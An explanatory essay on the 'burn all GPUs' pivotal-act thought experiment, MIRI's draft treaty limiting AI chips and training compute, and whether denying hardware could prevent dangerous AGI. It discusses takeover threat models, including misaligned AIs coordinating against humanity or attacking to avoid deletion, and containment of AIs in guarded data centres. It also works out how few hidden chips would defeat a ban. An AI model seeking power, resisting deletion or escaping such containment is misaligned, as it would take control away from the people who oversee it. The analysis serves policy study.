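# Keeping AI training hardware out of reach: what the goal of "burning all GPUs" requires and whether it can be achieved

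## Where the idea of "burning all GPUs" comes from

"Burning all GPUs" is a thought experiment from the debate about artificial intelligence (AI) safety. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a researcher and writer who co-founded the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) in Berkeley, uses it to stand for any action drastic enough to stop everyone else in the world from building a catastrophically dangerous AI. GPUs, or graphics processing units, are the best-known chips for building and running large AI systems. The reasoning is that without such chips, nobody could build artificial general intelligence (AGI), which performs at human level across all cognitive domains, or the superintelligence that might follow, which would be substantially smarter than humans at all cognitive tasks. Yudkowsky says he does not advocate burning GPUs. But governments could in principle use laws and treaties to work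 towards the same result, a world in which no other actor has or can get the hardware for AGI. A detailed draft of a treaty with a related aim has existed since November 2025.

### Chips, training and inference

A modern AI model is a very long list of numbers, called parameters or weights. Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025), in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, put the count at hundreds of billions to trillions. To produce an answer, a computer turns the question into numbers, multiplies these by the parameters, adds up the results and repeats the procedure through many layers. Each step is simple arithmetic, but there are an enormous number of steps, and most of them can run at the same time because they do not depend on one another. An ordinary processor does a few complicated tasks quickly, while a GPU does thousands of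 simple calculations at once. Engineers first developed GPUs for computer-game graphics, but the design also suits neural networks very well. An AI chip is a processor built for that arithmetic, such as Nvidia's data-centre GPUs or Google's TPU. Scher and colleagues acknowledge that no clear line separates AI chips from other advanced chips, so they count computing capacity instead of trying to list products.

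A FLOP is one arithmetic operation on floating-point numbers (the format in which computers store fractions). The size of a training run is measured by its total number of FLOP, and the speed of a chip by its FLOP per second. Nvidia's H100, a data-centre chip released in 2022, is rated at 989 trillion FLOP per second for 16-bit numbers. An H100-equivalent is that much capacity on any hardware, so analysts can add up the capacity of different chips in one figure. MIRI's *Summary* of the draft treaty puts the H100 at three to ten times the capacity of most consumer PC hardware. The price that Scher and colleagues give for a larger set implies that one H100 cost roughly $30,000 in 2025. The H100-equivalent leaves out memory, which also matters in training, though Scher and colleagues think it matters less than speed.

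Training creates or changes a model by adjusting its parameters. A program feeds the model a piece of text, measures the error in its prediction, shifts the parameters slightly in the direction that would have reduced the error, and repeats this across a large part of the written internet. Later rounds of training, on worked examples or by trial and error with rewards, adjust the same parameters further. Inference runs a finished model to calculate an output, without changing its parameters.

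Training a leading AI model takes thousands of chips. Scher and colleagues estimate that training DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese model released in January 2025, took about 4 × 10²⁴ FLOP. A single H100 at its full rated speed would take about 128 years to do this. Chips spend part of their time waiting for data, so half the rated speed is a more realistic assumption, and at that speed 2,000 H100s would finish in about seven weeks. DeepSeek-R1 was not among the largest models of its time. According to MIRI, developers had trained about 30 models with more than 10²⁵ FLOP each by 2025, beginning with GPT-4, and any of those would take a single H100 more than three centuries at full speed. The chips must also exchange results constantly during training, because every adjustment to the model depends on what all of them have just computed, so developers put them close together on a very fast network. The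 idea of controlling AI through hardware rests on the fact that a cluster for training a leading model is large and expensive, uses a lot of power, and has a fixed location.

Inference needs much less hardware than training. One copy of a finished model runs on a modest number of chips, sometimes just one, and answers a question in seconds or minutes. A company with millions of customers still needs a great many chips, but they can work in small separate groups. Anyone who downloads or steals a finished model can therefore use it with a small fraction of the hardware its developer needed to train it. This makes keeping hardware out of reach far better for preventing a dangerous model from being created than for containing one that already exists. Scher and colleagues say that once somebody has trained a system that could cause a catastrophe through inference alone, governments would have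 to control inference too, with more invasive measures. They also see an early sign of trouble in reasoning models, such as OpenAI's o-series, which become more capable by computing for longer on each question, so that capability depends less on large training runs.

### The pivotal act

Yudkowsky's idea of burning all GPUs is an example of what he calls a pivotal act. He explained the term in 2015 on Arbital, a website of explanatory articles. In the forum post *"Pivotal Acts" means something specific*, the author recalls hearing people discuss the term only from 2020, and thinks it spread after MIRI released a series of conversations in 2021. The author also suspects that most people picked the term up from context and never read Yudkowsky's Arbital article.

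Arbital's *Pivotal act* uses the term for actions that "will make a large positive difference a billion years later", which excludes actions whose effects fade. The article calls the term "guarded", meaning deliberately narrow, because people are tempted to stretch it to cover whatever they already wanted to work on. One example is a researcher who applies for AI safety funding to write about driverless trucks and unemployment. The researcher might argue that unemployment could slow growth, that slower growth could make countries more hostile to each other, and that hostility would make an AI arms race harder to prevent. Even if this is true, the paper would not be pivotal, because it would be one small influence among thousands. Until late 2021, "pivotal" also covered catastrophes, but researchers have since kept it for good events. In the AI debate it has come to mean a single large action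 by one actor that permanently moves humanity off a dangerous path, above all by preventing any other actor from building a catastrophic AI.

One of the candidates Arbital lists is enhancing human intelligence so much that the best enhanced people are qualitatively smarter than the smartest unenhanced ones. The others involve a "Task AGI", an AGI that carries out limited jobs on instruction. It might upload human researchers into computers and run them at high speed, which would give them decades or centuries to work on alignment (the problem of making an AI reliably do what its makers intend). It might prevent any hostile superintelligence from being created. Or it might develop nanotechnology that lets its operators directly achieve one of the other items. Burning all GPUs falls under preventing hostile superintelligences.

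Arbital's non-examples include great achievements that would leave the AI problem unchanged, such as curing cancer and proving the Riemann Hypothesis. Making a billion dollars on the stock market fails for the same reason, as do driverless cars that put drivers out of work and an expensive, unreliable method of adding five IQ points. Arbital lists two borderline cases: a widely used gene therapy that raises everybody to an IQ of at least 120, and a unified world government with a powerful monitoring regime for dangerous technologies. The second is the entry most similar to states monitoring AI hardware. Since Arbital considers it only borderline, it is doubtful that even a very strong monitoring regime would be enough by Arbital's standard.

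A card game in the same article helps explain the doubt. Somebody deals from a deck until an ace turns up. The few aces in the deck stand for superintelligences, red for good ones and black for bad ones. A card that slows the dealing by one per cent makes no important difference, while a joker that permanently kept all aces in the deck would change everything, though not necessarily for the better. Taking away the hardware for AGI is an attempt to stop the dealing, and its value depends on how long the dealing stays stopped and what people do with the time.

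### From "melt" to "burn"

The example became widely known through a conversation on the chat service Discord on 5 September 2021, in which Yudkowsky and Richard Ngo, a more optimistic AI researcher, discussed how hard alignment is. Ngo asked what kinds of AI Yudkowsky had in mind when he called the problem difficult. Yudkowsky replied that after the first AGI there would be, at best, a period of three months to two years in which only a very few actors had one. Within that period, somebody would have to use an AGI to keep the later arrivals from destroying the world. His example was self-replicating "nanosystems", molecular-scale machines that would spread through the open air and only melt GPUs, until all of them were destroyed.

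In the same message he said that this was not his actual plan. Machines that roam the whole outdoor world meet endless complications, so building an AI that could deploy them safely would take an immense amount of alignment work. He thought other acts would be easier to align, and had one in mind that he did not name. He believed that every sufficiently powerful act lies outside the Overton window, the range of proposals that people will discuss as respectable politics. He therefore used "melt all GPUs" to convey how much power was required and how shocking the real act would be. If somebody was outraged, he could truthfully answer that he had no plan to do it. At least one reader of the published conversation found this an odd reassurance, since he goes on to recommend something equally extreme. Another thought the stand-in was useful because it marked the discussion as theoretical.

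In the comments under the dialogue, a reader asked whether a nuclear strike on every semiconductor factory on earth would count as pivotal. Yudkowsky thought it would not, because a generation later people would have rebuilt the factories, or better algorithms would allow the old GPU farms to run an AGI. The reader objected that ten extra years would be worth a great deal to anyone who expected to die within two. Yudkowsky replied that nanomachines would count if they melted all the GPU farms and also prevented anyone from building a new system with more than one networked GPU. He wrote that this "suspends AGI development indefinitely pending an unlock".

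In this version, preventing new GPU farms takes more work than melting the existing ones. The melting happens once, but keeping every later machine to a single GPU requires permanent surveillance of the planet, and somebody has to hold the key for the "unlock". Another commenter saw two gaps. Ordinary processors can do much of what GPUs do, and chip designers would study the nanomachines, work out which features they detect, and design an AI chip that they would miss. The reply was that whoever could melt the world's GPUs could also take the further steps needed. That is fair within the thought experiment, which assumes a nearly unlimited tool, but those further steps are the hard part for governments that rely on inspectors and customs officers.

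Yudkowsky himself called the example unrealistic, for both political and technical reasons. Even if somebody solved alignment, he could not see how anyone would get into a position to act, because he did not expect the owners of the big AI laboratories or their governments to knowingly go along with any deliberate pivotal act.

In June 2022 Yudkowsky used the example again, as "burn all GPUs", in *AGI Ruin*, a long list of reasons why he expects AGI to kill everyone. He described it as a mild overestimate of the power that an adequate act requires. He overestimated on purpose, because if burning all GPUs were exactly the minimum, it would be the correct plan and he could no longer deny wanting it. He also tested clever alignment schemes by asking how they could help to align a system able to shut down all the GPUs in the world, and he wrote that many schemes fail this test. In a passage that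 *Pivotal outcomes and pivotal processes* (Critch, 2022) quotes at length, he argued that burning all GPUs would actually stop a rival laboratory from destroying the world six months later, whereas milder uses of AI, such as releasing a language model on Twitter to improve public debate, would not.

### The act and the outcome

Critch agreed that humanity needs a large change of course but objected to getting all of it from one actor. He distinguished the pivotal act from the pivotal outcome, the state of the world that the act aims to produce, and pointed out that many people and institutions could each bring about part of that outcome. His example was an "AI immune system", made up of a far more secure internet and a network of devices that emit electromagnetic pulses to physically shut down any equipment that appears to be running a rogue AI. He would call it a pivotal act if a single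 institution imposed this system on the world, and a pivotal process if several states and companies each designed, built and installed part of it. He thought the process safer, partly because a laboratory known to be planning a unilateral act would frighten its rivals.

Replying in the comments under the essay, Yudkowsky gave a second reason for his example. He asked who would run the world dictatorship in charge of the pulse emitters, and what violence it would use on countries that refused to have their computers monitored. He then wrote, "I said 'burn all GPUs' to be frank about these things being scary." He added that proposals sound milder when they and the steps leading to them stay vague. This reason fits a little awkwardly with his 2021 explanation that the advantage of the example was that he could disclaim it. The two are compatible if one ignores the nanomachines and takes the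 example as an honest indication of how drastic an adequate measure must be. His challenge also applies to outcomes that many parties bring about together, because a ban on hardware needs somebody to enforce it, however many governments sign.

For AI chips, the act is destroying the hardware, and the outcome is that nobody else has any or can get it. Either can occur without the other. A strike on every chip factory would be an enormous act, but on Yudkowsky's estimate the outcome would last only about a generation. Governments could come close to the outcome without burning any chips if they found the existing stock, kept it under guard and controlled what the factories make. The outcome also has several versions, depending on who is left with hardware: one actor, a group of states that watch over it together, or nobody. The following sections examine these versions and leave the nanomachines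 aside.

### MIRI's draft agreement

The fullest description of a related state of the world comes from MIRI's Technical Governance Team. The team first put a preliminary sketch, *A Draft of a Treaty, with Annotations*, on the website of the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. In November 2025 Scher and colleagues published a complete treaty text of fifteen articles with commentary, which Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2026) republished under the same title in the proceedings of the IASEAI conference in July 2026. A coalition led by the United States and China would ban training runs above a FLOP limit, restrict research that leads towards superintelligence, and track chips. Any cluster above the draft's registration limit of 16 H100-equivalents would have to be in a monitored facility, where inspectors check what it is doing. People could own and use hardware below the limit freely.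 Monitored chips would keep running today's models instead of being burned, and factories could keep producing under supervision. Scher and colleagues acknowledge that a country that breaks the agreement would have a shorter path to superintelligence than if all the chips were gone. They accept this risk to make the agreement politically viable and to keep existing AI in use. They believe the agreement would be technically sufficient if states adopted it now, but say the political will for it does not yet exist.

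## How the absence of hardware is supposed to make the future safe

The argument that the future would be safe if no other actor had the hardware for AGI has four premises and an intermediate conclusion:

1. A single careless builder of AGI could cause a catastrophe that nobody can reverse.
2. Building AGI takes hardware of a recognisable kind, and a lot of it.
3. No other actor has this hardware or can get it.

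Therefore, no other actor builds AGI.

4. This situation lasts long enough, and people use the time for something that makes later AGI safe.

Therefore, the future is safe.

The intermediate conclusion follows from premises 2 and 3, but only while both are true. Premise 1 explains why that conclusion matters. None of the three gives a reason to expect AGI to be less dangerous once somebody builds it. If the hardware came back after fifteen years and researchers had learned nothing, the world would then face the same danger. Premises 1 to 3 therefore justify expecting only a delay, and the claim of safety depends on premise 4.

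### One careless builder

Scher and colleagues base premise 1 on the fact that nobody can write a goal into a model by hand or reliably check which goals it acquired in training. They argue that a sufficiently capable system with the wrong goals could permanently disempower humanity. It might cause human extinction deliberately, to keep people from building a competing AI, or as a side effect of pursuing goals that do not include human survival. Their argument is mainly about superintelligence, but it also covers AGI because a system that can do AI research might produce a superintelligence within months or a few years.

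*AI could defeat all of us combined* reaches a similar conclusion without assuming superintelligence. AIs with roughly human abilities could come to outnumber people and control more resources, and would then have the advantage if they coordinated against humanity. This would take an enormous number of running copies, all of which need chips, so a careless builder with one modest cluster could not cause such a catastrophe without first getting far more hardware. If the danger comes from the number of AIs, a shortage of chips would limit the damage even after somebody has built AGI, but it would not protect against a superintelligence that can do its harm from a few machines.

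The evidence for premise 1 is mostly expert opinion. In a 2023 survey that Scher and colleagues cite, 38% of respondents, drawn from top AI conferences, saw at least a 10% chance of an extremely bad outcome such as extinction if AI comes to outperform humans at all tasks. Dario Amodei, the head of the AI company Anthropic, has put the chance of something going catastrophically wrong on the scale of civilisation at 10 to 25%. *The Problem*, an essay in favour of a halt by governments, cites a report for the US State Department in which the firm Gladstone AI warned of an extinction-level threat from loss of control. These judgements are about AI as a whole, not what one careless builder could do alone, and there are no past cases to check them against. But premise 1 is only a claim about what could happen. Semafor reports that accelerationists, who want faster AI development, reject the notion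 that superintelligence will inevitably destroy humanity, and they may be right about that without premise 1 being false.

### Hardware that everybody else lacks

Premise 2 describes today's AI well but could stop being true. Scher and colleagues think that methods other than deep learning (the training of large neural networks) would probably need far less computing, and they admit that the agreement they propose might not hold up if such a method succeeded. Steven Byrnes, an AI safety researcher, expects the decisive advances to come from small experiments with toy models. He thinks that once people know the new method, tens of thousands of actors around the world will be able to train a superintelligence from scratch.

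In *Introduction for and reactions to Plan A*, a discussion of a 2026 proposal for an American and Chinese slowdown, one contributor replies that sudden advances of this kind, which work with much less computing than the leading models use, seem to be rare. That is reassuring over a few years but much less so over several decades. If the chance of such a discovery were 2% a year, the chance of at least one would be about 10% over five years and 45% over thirty.

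Premise 3 has to hold for everyone. Scher and colleagues estimate that if the United States stopped alone, the nearest Chinese company would catch up in about six months. If the United States and China both stopped but did nothing to stop other countries, the next actor would probably catch up in a couple of years. It is unclear how much longer any of them would then need to reach superintelligence. The delay depends on the fastest actor left out, so recruiting other cautious participants adds little time while one capable competitor still has chips.

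### A costly delay or a suspension

Yudkowsky's refusal to count a nuclear strike on every semiconductor factory as pivotal makes more sense when one considers what a completely successful strike would do. It would stop the supply of new chips that day, but the chips in existing data centres would keep working, so premise 3 would be false from the start for anybody who already owned enough of them for AGI. If even the largest clusters were too small for AGI, the delay would last until rebuilt factories made premise 3 false or better algorithms made premise 2 false. Yudkowsky accepted that the world would be different by then, but did not think it would obviously be better.

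The reader who valued ten extra years wanted them for research. For someone who expects AI to kill everyone in six months to two years, ten more years is five to twenty times as long to solve alignment. This is a fair point, and Yudkowsky's answer about nanomachines does not refute it. The strike would prevent extinction if alignment takes eight years of work, but would only postpone it if alignment takes thirty. A nuclear strike is also an unusually bad way to gain research time, since few people would be studying neural networks in the years after attacks on Taiwan, the United States and China.

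Yudkowsky contrasted such a "brief spasmodic costly delay" with a suspension "pending an unlock". The two differ mainly in what ends them. A delay ends when the factories are running again or the algorithms are good enough, whether or not anybody has learned to build AGI safely, but the people in charge of a suspension decide when it ends, so they can in principle hold out until the research is finished. A commenter on *If we solve alignment, do we die anyway?*, an essay by Seth Herd, noticed that people use "pivotal act" both for gaining control of the world forever and for preventing any other AGI from gaining it in the foreseeable future. The commenter thought the second might be much easier. A suspension needs only the second, provided that somebody can keep renewing it.

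*Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* (2026) models when waiting is worthwhile for a single AI laboratory. Let A be the total hazard still ahead on the laboratory's planned path, w the monthly hazard of staying at its present level of capability, and m the safety knowledge that a month of research adds. Waiting reduces the hazard ahead at the rate m × A and adds exposure at the rate w, so it is worthwhile as long as m × A exceeds w. The monthly exposure also shrinks as knowledge accumulates. A pause of δ months adds as much exposure as (1 − e^(−mδ))/m months at the initial hazard, so with m = 0.05 a twelve-month pause adds about nine months' worth. If premise 1 is right and today's models are fairly harmless, A is far larger than w, and even slow research makes waiting worthwhile. But if nobody learns anything during the halt, m is zero and waiting only adds exposure.

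This calculation assumes that the laboratory resumes exactly the path it left. *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* points out that this assumption fails when compute is growing, because a laboratory that waits has more compute when it resumes. The same would happen worldwide under MIRI's draft, which lets chip factories keep producing. After a long halt, the stock of monitored chips could be much larger than at the start, and whoever resumed training could move much faster than anyone can now. Destroying the chips and factories avoids this problem but requires sacrificing much more.

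### What people would do with the time

The main purpose of a halt is to give alignment research more time. Scher and colleagues think that a five-year pause might reduce the risk substantially but might also be too short. Nobody knows how hard the problem is, so they want an agreement that can last for decades, though world leaders could end it early if they came to believe a shorter halt was acceptable. AI systems might shorten the wait by doing the research themselves, but Scher and colleagues would not rely on this. The first AGIs may be unable to solve the problem quickly, more capable ones are more dangerous to create, and it would be hard to be confident that either kind was really trying to help.

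A halt may also make alignment research harder. According to *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines*, further development can make safety research more productive and its results easier to apply to later systems, though it doesn't protect against the hazards along the way. If development stopped at the models of 2025, researchers would have only those models to study for decades. Scher and colleagues themselves expect far tougher alignment problems to appear only at capability levels where humanity could not recover from a failure. That is a strong reason to stop before those levels, but it also casts doubt on whether research below them will be enough.

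Human cognitive enhancement might help if today's researchers are not clever enough. *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* (Bostrom, 2026) notes that Yudkowsky and his co-author Nate Soares seem to want superintelligence eventually, after a very long delay, and that they suggest a team of genetically engineered geniuses should guide the transition. This is by far the slowest use of a halt. In the online discussion of the American and Chinese slowdown, somebody who is starting an organisation to study adult enhancement said it was much harder than germline engineering, which changes the genes that children inherit. They thought germline engineering was quite likely to work within a couple of decades. The children would then have to grow up and learn the field, so the halt would probably have to last about forty years.

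Societies would also need time to build institutions, even if alignment turned out to be easy. Scher and colleagues think world leaders will want at least years to deal with misuse, mass unemployment and concentrated power. Herd gives one reason why solving alignment might not be enough. If every AGI reliably obeys its owner and nobody prevents others from building more, he expects a growing number of AGIs that can improve themselves. In *Keep the Future Human*, Aguirre (2025) proposes hard caps on the computation used to train and run AI. Meanwhile, developers would build "Tool AI", which can be very capable but lacks the combination of high autonomy, broad generality and superhuman intelligence. They would build stronger systems only after people had the scientific understanding and institutions to do so safely, and humanity as a whole had decided to go ahead.

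The longer these tasks take, the harder the halt is to maintain. The slowdown proposal, *AI 2040: Plan A*, comes from the AI Futures Project, a research group led by the former OpenAI researcher Daniel Kokotajlo, and would delay superintelligence until 2040. Kokotajlo said in Axios' *First look* (2026) that society would then have more time to prepare and to solve the problems involved. Scott Alexander, a blogger who contributed some of the writing, explains in *Introducing Plan A* why the delay should not last much longer than a decade or two:

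- The agreement might collapse, as several arms-control agreements have.
- A country that had secretly kept 1.5% of its computing capacity might reach a decisive advantage after somewhat more than a decade.
- Better chips and algorithms would eventually bring dangerous training within reach of an academic laboratory.
- Nuclear war, engineered pandemics and other dangers that safe AI might reduce would continue in the meantime.

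If he is right, alignment researchers may have enough time, but genetically engineered geniuses almost certainly do not.

### Three versions of the goal

"No other actor" does not specify who the first actor is. Under sole possession, one government or company keeps the hardware and everybody else loses it. This has the advantage that the holder no longer has to race. But premise 1 applies to the holder too, since a careless monopolist can cause the same catastrophe as a careless competitor. The argument therefore needs a fifth premise, that what the holder builds is safe and that the holder uses it in a way others can accept. In Yudkowsky's nanomachine scenario, somebody must have a working AGI before the GPUs melt, so the fifth premise has to be true before the time for alignment research begins.

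*AGI deployment as an act of aggression* argues that even an aligned AGI would greatly advance whatever values it encodes and could change the world in ways that most people don't want. Those people, possibly including governments with nuclear weapons, might well see its deployment as an attack. Sole possession of an AGI would also concentrate power to an extreme degree.

MIRI's draft and Plan A both place the hardware under the joint supervision of several states, but they use the chips differently. In MIRI's draft, the chips run existing models and nobody trains AGI. Under Plan A, the United States and China raise a common ceiling on capability step by step. By the mid-2030s, monitored data centres would hold AIs at the level of the best human experts, and vast numbers of them would work on alignment. According to *Introducing Plan A*, the safety case rests mainly on "control", which means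 keeping the AIs in guarded data centres that they could not leave even if they were misaligned. Plan A therefore allows people to build AGI before anybody has solved alignment, and its safety depends on guarding the data centres as well as on the lack of hardware elsewhere.

Plan A is a slowdown only compared with an uncontrolled race. According to *AI 2027's author returns with a plan to change the ending*, a summary of an interview with Kokotajlo, the economy would still roughly double every year, and only 8% of Americans would be in paid work by the mid-2030s. One reader of Plan A found it hard to believe that humanity would still have a choice about handing over power after ten years with millions of human-level AIs.

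Joint supervision also fails if a supervisor withdraws. *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (2026) uses game theory to show that a moratorium could be in a state's own interest only if the harm from an uncontrolled superintelligence exceeds the expected benefits of geopolitical supremacy. It therefore matters whether governments believe Premise 1, as well as whether it is true, because a government that doubts the catastrophe has less reason to stop and more reason to cheat.

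Under general removal, nobody has the hardware. *Systematically dismantle the AI compute supply chain* proposes getting rid of advanced AI chips and the factories that build them, to avoid a choice between a government that spies on everything and terrorists with biological weapons. This version needs no fifth premise about the holder, and it leaves no monitored stock for a government to seize. Its weakness is that a hidden cluster gives a greater advantage when nobody else has one. A participant in the discussion of Plan A gave the example of a secret project with 100,000 GPUs. Such a project would bring little strategic advantage while the great powers have far more GPUs, but it might bring a large one if they had dismantled theirs and negotiations over a restart dragged on for years. Everybody would also lose today's AI, including any use it has in alignment research.

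### Defence without denial

If the rest of the world could protect itself against a dangerous AGI, premise 1 would be false and nobody's hardware would need to be taken away. *Unpacking the dynamics of AGI conflict* states that a pre-emptive strike is necessary only if one cannot realistically defend against the attacker. Where defence is easier than attack, building defences makes at least as much sense as striking first.

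*AI offense defense balance in a multipolar world* considers it plausible that the first misaligned AIs to seek power would be no stronger than humanity. Such an AI might still attack, either because it would otherwise be deleted and prefers a small chance of success, or because it overestimates its chances. Defenders could then learn from attacks they survive, and governments would get a warning. *Six thoughts on AI safety* argues that humanity could survive even a misaligned superintelligence.

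Scher and colleagues consider defensive technology worthwhile but insufficient. They expect AI to produce or accelerate some technologies, possibly including biological weapons, that are cheap to use for attack and infeasible to defend against. Even where defence eventually wins, attackers may be ahead at first. For example, it may eventually be possible to secure all critical computer systems, but AIs that can attack them will probably exist before other AIs have finished securing them. A superintelligence might also create new kinds of attack, such as advanced nanotechnology or novel methods of psychological manipulation.

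A critic of *Six thoughts on AI safety* adds that aligned AIs would have to find a defence against every one of these technologies in time, and that a single failure could be fatal. The chance of stopping them all falls quickly as their number grows. If there were ten, and defenders had an independent 95% chance of stopping each, they would stop all ten only about 60% of the time.

These replies support different policies. The computer security example supports a limited delay, because the danger passes once the defenders have caught up. Only weapons that remain easier to use than to stop would justify withholding hardware indefinitely. Defenders who rely on AI also need chips, so a defensive strategy fits much better with joint supervision of hardware than with removing it from everyone.

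In the comments under the essay on offence and defence, Herd concludes that probably only nonproliferation or a benevolent takeover can work in the long term. He recommends Byrnes's essay "What does it take to defend the world against out-of-control AGIs?" for its discussion of existing nuclear weapons, which he considers the biggest risk. Nuclear arsenals make any defensive plan harder, because an AGI that got them launched would not have to invent a weapon.

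### The cost of waiting

The philosopher Nick Bostrom disputes that waiting is the cautious choice. He compares developing superintelligence to risky surgery for a disease that will otherwise kill the patient. About 170,000 people die every day, and a superintelligence might cure most of what kills them. In his simplest calculation, the average person has 40 years left without superintelligence and about 1,400 with it, assuming medicine could hold everyone's risk of death at that of a healthy 20-year-old. If launching it now would kill everyone with probability x, the launch still raises life expectancy when (1 − x) × 1,400 is greater than 40, meaning x is below about 97%. If superintelligence added only 20 years, the limit would fall to about 33%.

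When Bostrom accounts for safety research during a wait, the best delay is usually less than ten years. It is longer if the initial risk is very high and research is slow. A long wait is unnecessary if safety research advances very fast, and nearly pointless if it advances very slowly. Under many of his assumptions, the best course is to move quickly to AGI and then pause briefly before full deployment, which is almost the opposite of taking the hardware away first. He also warns that a poorly implemented pause could do more harm than good.

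The 97% figure depends on counting only expected years of life. A critic pointed out that the same formula would justify killing 97% of humanity for certain so that the other 3% could live for 1,400 years, which almost everybody would find monstrous. In *Full speed ahead*, Haggstrom calls accelerating AI in the present circumstances abhorrent. Bostrom deliberately considers only people alive today. He cites his own 2003 work to show that if future generations also count, even very long delays can be best when they reduce extinction risk. A government that gives those generations substantial weight therefore has reason to wait longer than his single-digit number of years, as long as the research keeps progressing.

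## How much hardware would have to be out of reach

A ban on AGI hardware can leave the world with computers, as long as nobody outside the arrangement can assemble enough computing power to train AGI within a practical time. That threshold depends on how much computation training AGI takes, which nobody knows. For any assumed amount, simple arithmetic gives the number of chips needed to finish in a given time.

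### From chips to training runs

The size of a training run is the product of four quantities:

training compute = number of chips × peak speed × utilisation × time

Peak speed is a chip's rated maximum in FLOP per second, and utilisation is the share of that maximum that a training run achieves. An H100's peak is about 2 × 10¹⁵ FLOP per second with 8-bit numbers, roughly twice its peak with the more precise 16-bit numbers. Training with 8-bit numbers is now common at the major AI laboratories, according to *AI Chip Sales*, a database from the research institute Epoch AI. At 50% utilisation, one H100 does about 10¹⁵ useful FLOP per second, or roughly 3.1 × 10²² FLOP over the 31.5 million seconds in a year.

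Chips and time are interchangeable in this formula. Ten times as many chips finish the same run in a tenth of the time, provided the connections between them are fast enough. A company in a race can't use many fewer chips and wait longer, because a run that took five years would be obsolete before it ended. But if everybody else had stopped, a secret project could train slowly with fewer chips.

### The limits in MIRI's draft

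Scher and colleagues set limits on both the total compute of a training run and the size of a cluster. They describe these numbers as best guesses that would need further study.

The draft prohibits any training run above 10²⁴ FLOP. Scher and colleagues chose this limit because they expect models below it to be safe with 2025 algorithms, and because it leaves some room for algorithms to improve. The limit is slightly below the compute developers were already using. DeepSeek-V3, a Chinese model near the state of the art in August 2025, took about 3 × 10²⁴ FLOP to train. Arms-control treaties have set limits below existing levels before. For example, the Washington Naval Treaty of 1922 made the United States and other naval powers scrap dozens of large warships.

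By mid-2025, 50 to 100 models were already above the limit, and anyone can download many of them. Governments cannot realistically stop people from using these models, but they can restrict how much people change them. The draft therefore sets a separate limit of 10²³ FLOP for further training of models that existed before the agreement.

Training runs between 10²² and 10²⁴ FLOP would need approval and monitoring. A hobbyist would be unlikely to cross the lower limit by accident, since reaching it takes 16 H100s about a week, and models of this size have so far seemed harmless. Monitoring would also let inspectors notice if models trained with the same compute keep getting better. That would mean somebody is improving the algorithms in spite of the ban, and the inspectors could lower the limits.

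The registration limit of 16 H100-equivalents follows from these numbers. Sixteen H100s would take two years to reach 10²⁴ FLOP, which Scher and colleagues consider somewhat impractical. Sixteen cost about $500,000 in 2025, so very few individuals own that many. A lower limit would cover more clusters but be harder to enforce, because small clusters are difficult to find. Scher and colleagues still think the limit might have to come down to eight.

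A cluster must also be registered if its chips have more than 1,280 GB of memory in total, the amount in 16 H100s with 80 GB each. Scher and colleagues included this to prevent illegal training across many sites. In the most common form of such training, each site has to hold a complete copy of the model, so limiting memory also limits the size of the model.

The draft also counts each 8-bit operation as a full FLOP, even though it is less precise than a 16-bit one, so developers could not fit a larger training run under the limit by switching to lower precision.

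The first three columns below come from the tables that Scher and colleagues use to plan chip registration. The last column applies the same speed to a run of 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP, about the size of the largest run in Epoch AI's published estimates as of September 2025.

| H100-equivalents | Days to 10²² FLOP (monitoring) | Days to 10²⁴ FLOP (prohibition) | Time to 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100,000 | 0.001 | 0.1 | 58 days |
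| 10,000 | 0.012 | 1.2 | 1.6 years |
| 1,000 | 0.1 | 11.7 | 16 years |
| 100 | 1.2 | 116.9 | 160 years |
| 16 | 7.3 | 730.7 | 1,000 years |
| 1 | 116.9 | 11,691 | 16,000 years |

A data centre with 100,000 H100s passes the prohibition limit in less than three hours, so monthly inspections would be too infrequent. A facility of that size has to be monitored continuously or switched off. A cluster of 100 H100s takes about four months, which leaves time to detect it. An owner of 16 H100s, the largest cluster allowed without registration, could not repeat the biggest run of 2025 in a lifetime. The prohibition limit is 1/500 of the compute used in that run. This margin is large if AGI takes at least as much compute as the biggest models of 2025, but small if somebody finds a far more efficient method.

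### How complete the denial must be

A training run of 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP takes about 16,000 H100s for a year. In January 2026, Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Sales Data Explorer* put the total capacity of all AI chips sold by then at more than 15 million H100-equivalents. One actor could therefore do this run with about 0.1% of the world's stock.

The share has since shrunk. Epoch AI later estimated that manufacturers had sold about 20 million H100-equivalents by the end of 2025, with about 16 million in operation. Its *Data Insights* for 2026 report that computing capacity grew 2.6-fold in a year. At that rate, the total sold would have reached about 40 million by the autumn of 2026, and 16,000 H100s would be 0.04% of it. In the third quarter of 2026 alone, Google's supplier Broadcom shipped 2 million H100-equivalents of TPUs, enough for 125 such runs.

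These totals are rough. Epoch's estimates for individual chips are typically uncertain by a factor of about 1.5 in either direction. They cover only dedicated AI chips from the five largest designers (Nvidia, Google, Amazon, AMD and Huawei), and they do not subtract worn-out chips. But no plausible correction changes the conclusion that a very small part of the stock is enough. If inspectors found 99% of 20 million H100-equivalents, the missing 200,000 could finish a run of 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP in about a month.

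This calculation assumes the worst case, in which one actor holds every chip the inspectors missed. If the 200,000 chips were scattered in small groups among thousands of universities and companies, no owner could do much alone, but if a government had hidden them in two or three buildings, the ban would already have failed. The ban's success therefore depends on the largest number of chips kept by any one actor, or by any group of actors working together. Inspectors could miss many forgotten servers as long as they did not miss a secret programme. It helps that ownership is concentrated, with five companies holding 71% of the stock at the end of 2025, according to Epoch AI.

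The number of chips needed also depends on how long the run can take. A hidden project that took three years would need only about 5,300 H100s for the same run, while one trying to finish in three months, before anybody could react, would need about 64,000.

### How much compute AGI might take

All of this uses the largest training run of 2025 as a stand-in for AGI, and it may be a poor one. Scher and colleagues say that nobody knows what scale of training would produce particularly dangerous capabilities. They would prefer to limit capabilities directly, but they limit compute instead because nobody can confidently predict what a model will be able to do before training it.

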